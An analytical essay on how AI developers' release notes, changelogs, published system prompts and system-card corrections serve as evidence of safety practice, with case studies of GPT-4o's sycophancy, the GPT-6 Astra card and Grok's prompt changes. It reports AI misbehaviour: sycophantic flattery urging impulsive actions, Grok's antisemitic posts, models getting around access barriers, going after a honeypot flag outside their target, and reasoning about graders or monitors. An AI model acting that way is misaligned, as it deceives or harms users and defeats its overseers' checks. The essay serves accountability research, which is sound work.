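# Release notes and changelogs as evidence about AI developers' safety practice

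## What the public records are and how they can count as evidence

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models revise them constantly and publish records of some of the changes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, keeps a dated page of updates to its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of the instructions it gives them and lists corrections to its safety reports. Several companies also publish policies on catastrophic risk and reissue them from time to time. Customers read these documents to find out what a product now does. Researchers, journalists and regulators read them to judge how carefully a developer handles safety, because they can seldom observe the safety work directly.

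In 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results. During those weeks, according to the AI newsletter Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing.

### The six kinds of record

Release notes are a developer's published description, for users, of what changes in a new version of a product or model. Each set covers one release, and its writers choose what to include. Keep a Changelog, a convention that tens of thousands of open-source projects follow, describes release notes as a curated choice of headline changes, often in "a marketing voice". Research on ordinary software also suggests that they emphasise some kinds of change over others. *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub* (2022) summarises an analysis of 32,425 release notes from 1,000 projects,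 in which new features were the most frequent content for both application and system software. It also reports that interviews and surveys found discrepancies between the people who write release notes and the people who use them. A study of 612 release notes, reviewed in *SmartNote* (2025), found that makers of system software and libraries were more likely to record changes that break other people's code, while makers of software tools focused on enhancements. *Exploring Relevant Artifacts of Release Notes* (Nath, 2022) identifies duplicated and inconsistent content as persistent problems. Anyone who searches release notes for safety information is therefore relying on documents written mainly for other purposes.

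A changelog is a dated list of changes to a product, code base or document, kept across all its versions. The level of detail can vary a good deal within one list. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI recorded in its *Changelog* for programmers who build on its models that it had fixed a bug in image encoding. It named the two affected models and advised customers to rerun their own evaluations. On 7 October it recorded an update to "chat-latest", a label that points to the newest model in ChatGPT, without describing how the new version differed from the old one. The entries for June and August are almost identical to the October one.

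A commit history is the ordered record of every saved change to a set of files, with the author, date and message for each. Engineers write the messages as they work, mostly for one another. A tool such as Git stores the history and can show a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a text, under each entry. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* gives an example in which the message "Change version number" appears above a diff that changes 0.1.0 to 0.1.1, so anyone reading it can check the message against the change. The history covers only the files in that set, and AI developers keep most of their code private.

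A system prompt is the developer's written instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's message. It interests outsiders largely because it is written for the model, not the public. They can learn from it what the developer asks for in tone, caution and subject matter, but not whether the model complies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, with publishing system prompts, and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Even a developer that publishes system prompts may leave some out. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that, for its current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it does not publish.

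A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety testing and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. Its likely readers are researchers, business customers and regulators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long and opens with a changelog of corrections to the card.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The company writes it for its own staff, governments and the public. The evaluation organisation METR counted twelve published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, eight set conditions for halting its development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. A company can therefore change its commitments by issuing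 a new version. Some companies publish a redline with the new version, a copy that marks every change to the text since the last one.

### Why a model's record depends on description

Programmers can read source code, so if an engineer deletes the line that checks a password, the diff shows the missing check. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A computer can easily subtract the old weights from the new ones, but the result is another list of billions of numbers. Further training typically changes many of the weights slightly, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "do not help with this request". Researchers can learn something about the change by running both versions on the same questions or by studying the model's internals, but they cannot read it directly as they can with code. For most leading commercial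 models, they do not have the weights.

The remaining evidence is the developer's own description. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had improved the model's alignment through changes ranging from the mix of training data to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from scores. Outsiders can test whether Astra behaves better, but they can't inspect the changes to which OpenAI attributes the improvement.

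Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic states that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 carries additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A new classifier (a program that screens requests), a new system prompt or a new setting for how long a model reasons can each affect users. A reader who watches only for new model names will miss these changes.

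### Five things that "safety practice" can mean

People who argue about a developer's safety practice may mean different things by it. One is the developer's stated commitments, which its safety framework records directly. Because the framework's text is itself the commitment, comparing two versions shows exactly how the company's promises changed, but not whether it kept them.

Public records also include the written instructions that developers give their models. The obvious examples are system prompts and published specifications of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, whose revisions the company announces in its release notes. Where a developer stores its prompts in a public repository, as xAI does, the commit history records changes to them.

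Developers report pre-release testing in system cards, which outsiders can check only in part. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public. It found similar practices across the industry.

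Deployed behaviour is what the model does with users. Release notes and changelogs are relevant to it, but it is also the only sense of "safety practice" for which outsiders have good evidence of their own, because they can observe it by using the model.

Internal controls are the hardest to observe. They include who can access the weights, what the company monitors, and which checks can stop a release. OpenAI lists several for Astra: stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model does internally, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. System cards and announcements like these are nearly the only public record of internal controls. Commit histories can show how a company handles security flaws in its public code, but that is only a small part of its controls.

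A single passage can be evidence about several of these at once, and it can be favourable on some and less so on others. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said that updates to the Claude website's system prompt had largely dealt with this and with some child-safety weaknesses, and that it was still working on the problems in training. The report is favourable evidence about the testing, which found the regression. The evidence about deployed behaviour is more mixed, because customers who use the models through Anthropic's API do not receive that system prompt.

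### From an internal change to an outside reader

A change passes through several steps before anyone reads about it, and information can be lost at each one. ChatGPT lets users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. On 10 January 2026, for example, OpenAI shortened two of these settings, Light and Standard, for GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that users preferred faster replies. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it also unintentionally shortened the Extended setting in doing so. Information was lost here at the first step, because a developer cannot record a change it does not know it has made.

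Next, someone has to decide that a change deserves an entry. The page has no entry dated 10 January. The deliberate reductions and the accidental one both appear under 4 February, 25 days later, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting. Some selection is unavoidable, and Keep a Changelog recommends it on the grounds that a log of everything is mostly noise. But the person selecting may leave out something that matters to safety, through haste, secrecy or a different idea of what readers need.

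Developers also choose how precisely to describe a change. OpenAI wrote that it had "lowered" the thinking time and later made "another small reduction", but it gave no figures, so readers learn the direction of the changes but not their size. In May 2026 it described an update to GPT-5.5 Instant even more vaguely, saying it was meant "to improve response style and quality", which could describe almost any update.

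The text a developer publishes may not match what its system is running. xAI once blamed antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a line in its system prompt that told the model not to be afraid of offending people. The programmer Simon Willison looked for that line in the company's published prompt history and did not find it. He attributed this to xAI updating the public copy by hand, and urged the company to automate the updates.

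Somebody must also keep a copy, since a publisher can edit or replace a web page without trace. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* survive in two copies, whose newest entries are dated 28 May and 18 August 2026. Two entries from 2025 differ slightly between them. One of these reads "offer you to switch" in the earlier copy and "offer you the option to switch" in the later one. The copies come from different web hosts, so the difference may not reflect an edit, but it is visible only because both copies exist. Outside archives such as ConductAtlas (2026) store dated captures of system cards, each with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the text. Git attaches a similar code to each commit. As Git's *Rewriting History* explains, an engineer can reword, merge or delete commits, and doing so changes the codes of every commit that follows. Anyone who holds an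 earlier copy can therefore detect the rewriting, but outsiders have no earlier copy if the engineer rewrote the history before sharing it.

Last, an outsider may misread the record. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" in its card's summary of alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic says the summary did not match the body of the card, which a reader can check in the original version. Read alone, the edit looks like a more favourable verdict.

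### The likelihood ratio

Given all this, when does a record count as evidence? It supports the view that a developer's practice is good only if that record would be likelier under good practice than under bad. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(record | good practice) ÷ P(record | bad practice)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a given record if the developer's safety practice is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the practice is bad. A ratio above 1 favours good practice, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the record is no evidence either way, however reassuring it sounds. To update their belief, readers multiply their prior odds that the practice is good by this ratio.

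The numbers in this example are invented. A developer updates a chatbot, and a reader wants to know whether the developer repeated its self-harm tests before release. The reader initially puts the chance at 50%. Developer A nearly always publishes the results when it repeats such tests, and developer B seldom does. If either developer skips the tests, there is still a 5% chance that an entry reporting results appears, for example because someone carried over old figures.

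| Invented figures | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an entry if it repeated the tests | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of an entry if it did not | 5% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of an entry | 18 | 4 |
| Reader's belief that it repeated them, after seeing an entry | 95% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of a missing entry | 10 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.11 | 80 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.84 |
| Reader's belief that it repeated them, after seeing no entry | 10% | 46% |

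The same missing entry is strong evidence that developer A did not run the tests, but very weak evidence that developer B did not. If either developer had written only that the update "improves quality and safety", a phrase it would be equally likely to use whether or not it had run the tests, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the reader would still put the probability that it ran them at 50%.

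The absence of a changelog entry is evidence that nothing changed to the extent that the developer would have recorded a change. In 2014, Keep a Changelog's maintainers deleted the empty headings from their own changelog and remarked that people would have to assume the missing sections contained nothing notable. That assumption is fair if maintainers record changes consistently. In their current guidance, they warn that a changelog with only some of the changes "can mislead as much as no changelog", because readers assume it is complete.

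Information missing from one public record may also appear in another. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, which Transformer cited as a sign of declining transparency. In its release notes of 14 May 2025, OpenAI stated that the model had gone through standard safety evaluations and directed readers to a separate page for the results. It is still fair to criticize OpenAI's disclosure, but the missing card is weak evidence that the company did no testing.

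The ratio also depends on which sense of safety practice is meant. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. A company with no monitoring could hardly have written the entry reporting this honestly, so the ratio is well above 1 for internal controls. It is probably below 1 for testing before release, since thorough tests would more often have caught the problem before users encountered it.

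If the same staff wrote twenty entries under the same policy, a reader should not multiply the entries' ratios as if they were independent. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. The best guide is a case where the truth can be checked another way, such as when researchers compare two versions of a safety framework and count the changes that the developer's own summary left out.

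## Model release notes and corrections to system cards

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI published three sentences about an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that it had improved the model's timing in saving memories and its problem-solving in science and mathematics. It said it had also made "subtle changes to the way it responds", which made the model more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

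Users found that the new version flattered them. Examples spread on social media over the weekend, according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, and late on Sunday Altman conceded that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can be a safety problem as well as an irritation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

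OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The release notes have no entry for the system prompt change. They list the rollback under 29 April and give sycophancy as the reason.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". He much preferred the company's second, longer explanation, published on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

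In its longer account, OpenAI explains that it scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning with a set of reward signals. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

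OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

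OpenAI had not identified the fault, so it could not have warned of it in the release note. But the company knew that it had added a reward signal based on user ratings and that some of its testers had reservations. An outsider would have learned more about its safety practice from either fact than from the promise of "productive outcomes".

OpenAI admitted that its notes "didn't have enough information about the changes we'd made", and that it had not announced the update more prominently because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. It promised to tell users about updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates.

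### What release notes have contained since

Later entries show how far OpenAI kept these promises, and entries from Anthropic and Google provide a comparison. The sample is every entry on three pages that introduced a text or voice model to a group of users or changed one they already had. It excludes retirements, suspensions, revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec, image and video generators, features built on a model, and one entry that only extended a model to programmers. The pages are OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* from the promise to 18 August 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps from August 2025 to 12 November 2026, and Google's *Release Notes* for the Gemini app from 25 March 2025 to 29 July 2026.

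| Developer | Entries | Safety testing | Safeguards or monitoring | Stated limitations or a warning of mistakes | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Google | 14 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 |

Of the 51 entries, 42 contain nothing on any of the three subjects. (One OpenAI entry counts in two columns.) Some of the other nine contain very little. Anthropic's single entry announces the launch of Claude Fable 5, which the company describes as a model "we've made safe for general use" without explaining how. Google's three are warnings from March and April 2025 that an experimental model may behave unexpectedly and make mistakes.

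OpenAI's five entries, all from May to October 2025, are more specific. They include the o4-mini withdrawal and an October update that trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. None of the ten entries from 2026 has anything on safety testing, safeguards or limitations.

OpenAI's promise about known limitations applied to incremental updates. Nine of its entries cover such updates, and only one of them lists any limitations. In that entry, dated 7 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI warned that an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode could reduce audio quality and occasionally produce sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. The entries for the seven incremental updates that followed list none. In one of them, from May 2026, OpenAI tells users that they will lose canvas, a writing and coding tool, but presents this as a change of features.

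OpenAI has a better record of announcing small changes. In March 2026, for example, it published an entry about making GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". But the page lists only the updates that OpenAI announced, and OpenAI took 25 days to record at least one of them, the shorter thinking times of January 2026.

The page also lacks launch entries for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.1 first appears there as a model in its own right when OpenAI retires it. These gaps may reflect where OpenAI posts its announcements, since it also maintains the *ChatGPT release notes*, where it announced GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026. Anthropic also divides its records. Its page for the Claude apps has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, whose launch appears on its page for programmers on 9 November 2026.

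Developers normally put test results for a major launch in a system card, so silence in that launch's release notes is very weak evidence about testing. OpenAI says that it describes its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches", so the release note may be the only public account of a smaller change. The GPT-4o update was incremental, and it reached a product with 500 million weekly users.

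Notes for programmers sometimes contain more about safety, especially when a change might break customers' code or alter their bills. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced on 7 October 2026 that one of its tools for AI agents would open only web addresses that had already appeared in the session, which Anthropic said reduces the risk of an agent leaking data. On 24 September, Anthropic announced that it would resume charging for some requests that Claude refuses before producing any output. The charge covers three categories, including biology, in which Anthropic measures few false positives. The billing notice indicates that the company sorts refusals by type and checks how often they are mistaken, so it is better evidence of an internal control than a general statement that a model is safe.

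Developers also edit old entries. OpenAI's entry of 29 April 2025 links to the account it published on 2 May, so the link must have been added later, but the entry does not record the edit. In September 2026, Anthropic's note of 25 August included a sentence saying that Claude's memory was on by default for individual plans and off by default for organisations. By November that sentence was gone, again without a notice. Both edits may be innocent, but they show that an entry's text can be newer than its date.

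### Why notes were thin in 2024

In August 2024, well before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI employee Ted Sanders explained why the company's release notes were thin. He wrote in a comment, which Willison (2024) reproduced, that training a model "can be more discovery than invention" and that OpenAI often did not know exactly what would come out. He added that the company had long wanted to describe the differences between models but did not want to give "false confidence with a shallow story".

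Nine days later OpenAI made a similar argument in its release notes. The entry for a GPT-4o update began with the stock software phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI then said that users tended to prefer the new version, but that measuring and communicating detailed changes in behaviour was still a research problem.

The GPT-4o episode partly supports Sanders, because OpenAI was surprised by what it had trained. His explanation is less convincing for a flagship model in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on dozens of measures of behaviour. One test records whether the model looks for a way around a barrier at work, such as an access-denied error. Sol did so in 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort and Astra in 19%. Developers can now measure such differences, at least for the behaviours they think to test.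 When a developer describes a smaller update in one line about "style and quality", outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped the measurements or chose not to publish them.

### Fixed names and moving names

Outsiders can make some comparisons themselves if the developer keeps the old version available. Programmers request a model by name, and some names include the date of a snapshot, which is a saved version of the model. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 refers to a snapshot from 29 September 2025. A researcher can put the same questions to an old snapshot and a new one and compare the answers. If one refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, the researcher has evidence of a change in behaviour that does not depend on release notes.

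A moving name points to the newest version of a model. In March 2025, OpenAI released improvements to GPT-4o to programmers as the latest snapshot of "chatgpt-4o-latest", and planned to add them to a dated model within weeks. Software that used the moving name received the new behaviour without a code change. Outsiders could compare the versions afterwards only if they had saved answers from before the switch. OpenAI still offers a moving name, "chat-latest". When it updated "chat-latest" in August 2026, it recommended that businesses use GPT-5.6 Sol instead for production software.

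Developers eventually retire dated snapshots. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire that version of Sonnet 4.5 two months later. After a retirement, outsiders can no longer test the old model and have to rely on results they already have.

Many newer model names, such as claude-fable-5-2, have a version number but no date. Whether the model behind such a name can change depends on the developer's policy. According to Willison, in *Anthropic release notes*, Anthropic said in the Claude 3 era that it would change a model's dated identifier whenever it updated the model.

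A model's output can also change while its name stays the same. On 3 November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the text as AI-generated. All three models had been in use for months and kept their names. An outsider who noticed a difference in the output could not assume that the developer had retrained the model, because a watermark, a new classifier or a new system prompt could also be the cause.

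One name can also cover two versions at once. In a footnote, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses "GPT-5.6 Sol" to mean the version offered to programmers and in some of OpenAI's work products, and notes that the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is "slightly different". The Astra system card adds that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Someone who compares the score in Sol's own card with the score in Astra's card may therefore be comparing results from different versions or different tests.

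### Late cards, missing cards and appendices

System cards contain far more about safety than release notes do, but a developer may not publish one until after the model is in use. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 as an early preview labelled "experimental". Four days later it opened the model to everyone who used the Gemini app, still under that label, which suggests a limited trial. Google did not publish any safety test results for the model until weeks later.

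A system card published after the model's release can still show what the tests found. But unless it dates the tests, readers can't tell from it whether the developer finished them before the release or ran some in the weeks after.

GPT-4.1 never received a system card, and its safety results appeared only on a separate page. When the May 2025 release notes pointed to those results, programmers had already been using the model for about a month.

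Developers also have to decide how much documentation a variant of an existing model needs. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3, because the two share an underlying model. Relying on o3's card is reasonable for many questions, such as which requests the model was trained to refuse, but less so for questions about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI designed o3-pro to think for longer, and its reviewers preferred o3-pro's answers to o3's in every category they tested. If more thinking makes a model better at science and programming, it may also make it better at harmful tasks in those fields, and tests of o3 alone could underestimate o3-pro's ability to do them.

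Another option is to extend the existing card. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added one on its "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. This keeps related results together, but the card's contents grow while its title and original publication date stay the same. A citation to the card is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the date of the version used.

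The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100. They listed indicators and explained what a company would have to disclose to satisfy each one. They asked the companies to report on their own practices, gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI, and discussed their findings with the companies.

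The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

These figures probably overstate how much more secretive the industry became. The researchers changed the indicators for 2025 and assessed some companies for the first time, including xAI, whose low score pulled down the average. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Such changes are easy to miss because a company has little reason to announce that it has stopped publishing a figure.

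The index measures what companies disclose, not how safely they act. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so part of a score reflects the effort a company puts into answering the researchers. Wan and colleagues report that companies often run many evaluations of their main models but give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. When a developer corrects a figure in a system card, readers therefore usually have to take both the old figure and the new one on trust.

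### The corrections to the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's Astra system card opens with a change log, which had six entries under three dates by the end of September 2026. Two entries announce the appendices on the related models and on dots. The other four revise or qualify the 3 September version of the card.

The clearest correction is to Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public set of tests of how well and how safely models answer health questions. On 22 September OpenAI revised them "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". The log omits the old scores, but one is probably in the launch announcement, where OpenAI reported 63.4 for Astra on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' uses. The corrected card lists 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol has 60.5 in both documents, so Astra's lead over it grew from 2.9 points to 4.2.

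Readers can check part of the corrected result. Because longer answers tend to score better on this test, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 ≈ 64.7

The arithmetic is right, but readers cannot tell from it whether the configuration is right this time. The log contains no explanation of what the misconfiguration was, who noticed it, or whether OpenAI checked its other evaluations for the same fault.

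The error had made Astra look slightly worse than it was, and the error behind Anthropic's change from "low" to "very low" risk in the Fable 5 card had also made that model look worse. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but we might expect one because staff have more reason to look for a mistake in a test when the score is disappointing than when it is flattering. If a developer rechecked only its bad results, most of its corrections would favour it, even if every correction was honest.

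The first entry of 9 September goes in the opposite direction. In the launch announcement, OpenAI highlighted a test based on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI built the test in response to a recent security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which difficult ExploitGym problems were central. It chose very hard problems and planted a second flag as a honeypot in the test's own infrastructure, outside the assigned target, to tempt the model to cheat. OpenAI reported that Astra never went after the planted flag, while Sol, without its production safeguards, did 48% of the time.

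Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of what such results mean. It explained that the honeypot test covers two planted services in unusually difficult challenges, and that a rate of zero there "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". It also specified which evaluations it built after training was complete, which matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training without having learned to behave well in general. The score stayed at zero, but OpenAI drew a more modest conclusion from it. A developer interested only in looking good would have had little reason to make this change, unless critics had pressed for it. OpenAI did not record in the log what prompted the change.

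Another entry from the same day revises the section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of concentrating on the task. OpenAI clarified that it measures only the metagaming that a model writes out in its reasoning. It also added examples and removed a chart comparing an earlier metric, "to reduce confusion". The log records the removal, but readers need a copy of the earlier card to judge whether the chart was confusing or OpenAI may have had another reason to remove it.

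In the remaining entry, from 22 September, OpenAI says it has updated some of its alignment evaluations. The main text reports Astra's scores on the old versions, and the appendix reports its scores on the new ones. Without this notice, a reader might compare Sol and Luna with Astra using scores from different versions, and mistake the effect of the changed questions for a difference in behaviour.

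The log seems to omit at least one small edit. The card's opening summary closely follows the *Safety overview* that OpenAI published on launch day, but the summary's alignment paragraph now ends with an extra sentence about the evaluations' findings and limitations. The log lists changes to the alignment section but none to the summary. If the original card matched the overview, OpenAI also edited the summary without listing that change separately.

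A second discrepancy is harder to interpret. Sol's rate on the honeypot test is 48.2% in the launch announcement and 55.4% in the revised card. The card specifies maximum reasoning effort, so the two figures may come from different settings. There is no sign in the log that OpenAI changed the number, but the log does not preserve the earlier text, so it cannot rule out a change on its own.

The number of corrections is a poor measure of a developer's care. A long log can come from staff who keep checking their work or from a rushed first version, and an empty log can come from a flawless card or from one that nobody looked at again. The details of the corrections are more useful. OpenAI dated each entry, repeated the HealthBench notice beside the affected table, and gave a reason for the change. The correction appeared 19 days after publication, so anyone who used the HealthBench results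 before then relied on the wrong scores. These facts are reasonable evidence that someone at OpenAI was checking the card after release and was willing to correct it in public. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the original testing, since the same entry shows that a misconfigured evaluation got through whatever review preceded the launch. A correction log can also only include mistakes that somebody found. GPT-4o's sycophancy would not have appeared in one before the update reached users, because OpenAI had no test for it and so had no score to correct.

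## Published system prompts and behaviour specifications

On 22 January 2026 OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was changing the personality section of GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model "more conversational". The notes summarised the change without including the old or new text. When a developer publishes a prompt with its history, anyone can compare the versions and see when each instruction was added.

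A commit history can preserve changes to a system prompt so small that few people would otherwise notice them. In July 2025 xAI instructed its Grok 4 model not to search the web or the social network X when users asked about its identity. Willison noted in *14 posts tagged "grok"* that xAI later added the words "even when asked".

The date on a commit shows when someone saved the change to the public copy of the system prompt. Users may have started getting the new instruction earlier or later. The two dates reliably match only if the developer's software publishes each prompt as it goes live. Git also accepts any date the person making the commit supplies, so readers who rely on the date have to trust whoever maintains the repository.

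### Grok's prompt from February to July 2025

In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation on X. They found an instruction to ignore sources that named Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change and xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out. In a since-deleted post, Babuschkin also wrote that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do. At that time, users could read the prompts only by extracting them from the chatbot.

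At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies about baseball, cartoons and a picture of a dog. xAI called the edit unauthorised. It did not name the person responsible but admitted that the edit had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported. xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

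Outsiders soon used the repository. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend xAI added two instructions to Grok's public prompt: to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". The Verge reported the change on 7 July. The next morning, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described users' complaints about it. Journalists had therefore reported the new instructions before the events that made them notorious.

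Later on 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused the bot's replies in the evening. To anyone following the commits, the line xAI had added and then deleted now seemed to explain the hate speech completely.

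### The instructions that xAI blamed

On 10 July, Willison's initial "best guess" was that the two published lines were the root of the problem. Late the following night, xAI blamed a different set of instructions.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length from xAI's statement, which dates the fault to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI had updated "an upstream code path", meaning software that handles a post before the model answers it. The update unexpectedly restored some retired instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. xAI said it then ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one component at a time to see which ones matter, and identified three lines as the main causes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the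 tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human". In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to echo the hate speech of the users it was answering.

Willison found none of these lines in xAI's published prompt history and added a correction to his earlier post. xAI may have removed the lines before it opened the repository in May, or kept them in a part of its software that the repository never covered. Either way, the public prompt on the morning of 8 July did not include the instructions that, by xAI's account, mattered most.

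The timing fits xAI's explanation fairly well. The "politically incorrect" line had been in place since the weekend, whereas the worst posts came within hours of the update. The line's later return also gives xAI some support. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported on 11 July that xAI had removed the line for Grok 3, the model behind the offensive posts, but that the prompt for the newly released Grok 4 contained it. *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* (2025) describes the line as "briefly removed before being re-added". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that one revised version required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that Grok 4's prompt on GitHub contained the line after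 xAI's mid-July update.

BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported instead that the update seemed to remove the permission. The repository holds prompts for both the chat assistant and the bot on X, so the two reports may describe different files, or the same file at different times. A claim that xAI removed the line is therefore complete only if it includes the file and the date.

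These reports describe no second wave of posts on the same scale after the line returned, which suggests that the line alone may not have been enough to cause the first. This is weak evidence, because Grok 4 was a new model. xAI also had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation in which the harmful instructions were an accident, and outsiders cannot repeat the ablations from its statement.

Some observers doubted that a line in a prompt could by itself have caused Grok's Nazi rhetoric. Before xAI published its explanation, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said a change in training was a more likely cause than the deleted line. He told Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that relying on one system prompt alone to prevent such rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, argued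 that adjusting a prompt cannot push other companies' models into racism. This objection applies equally to the three lines that xAI blamed.

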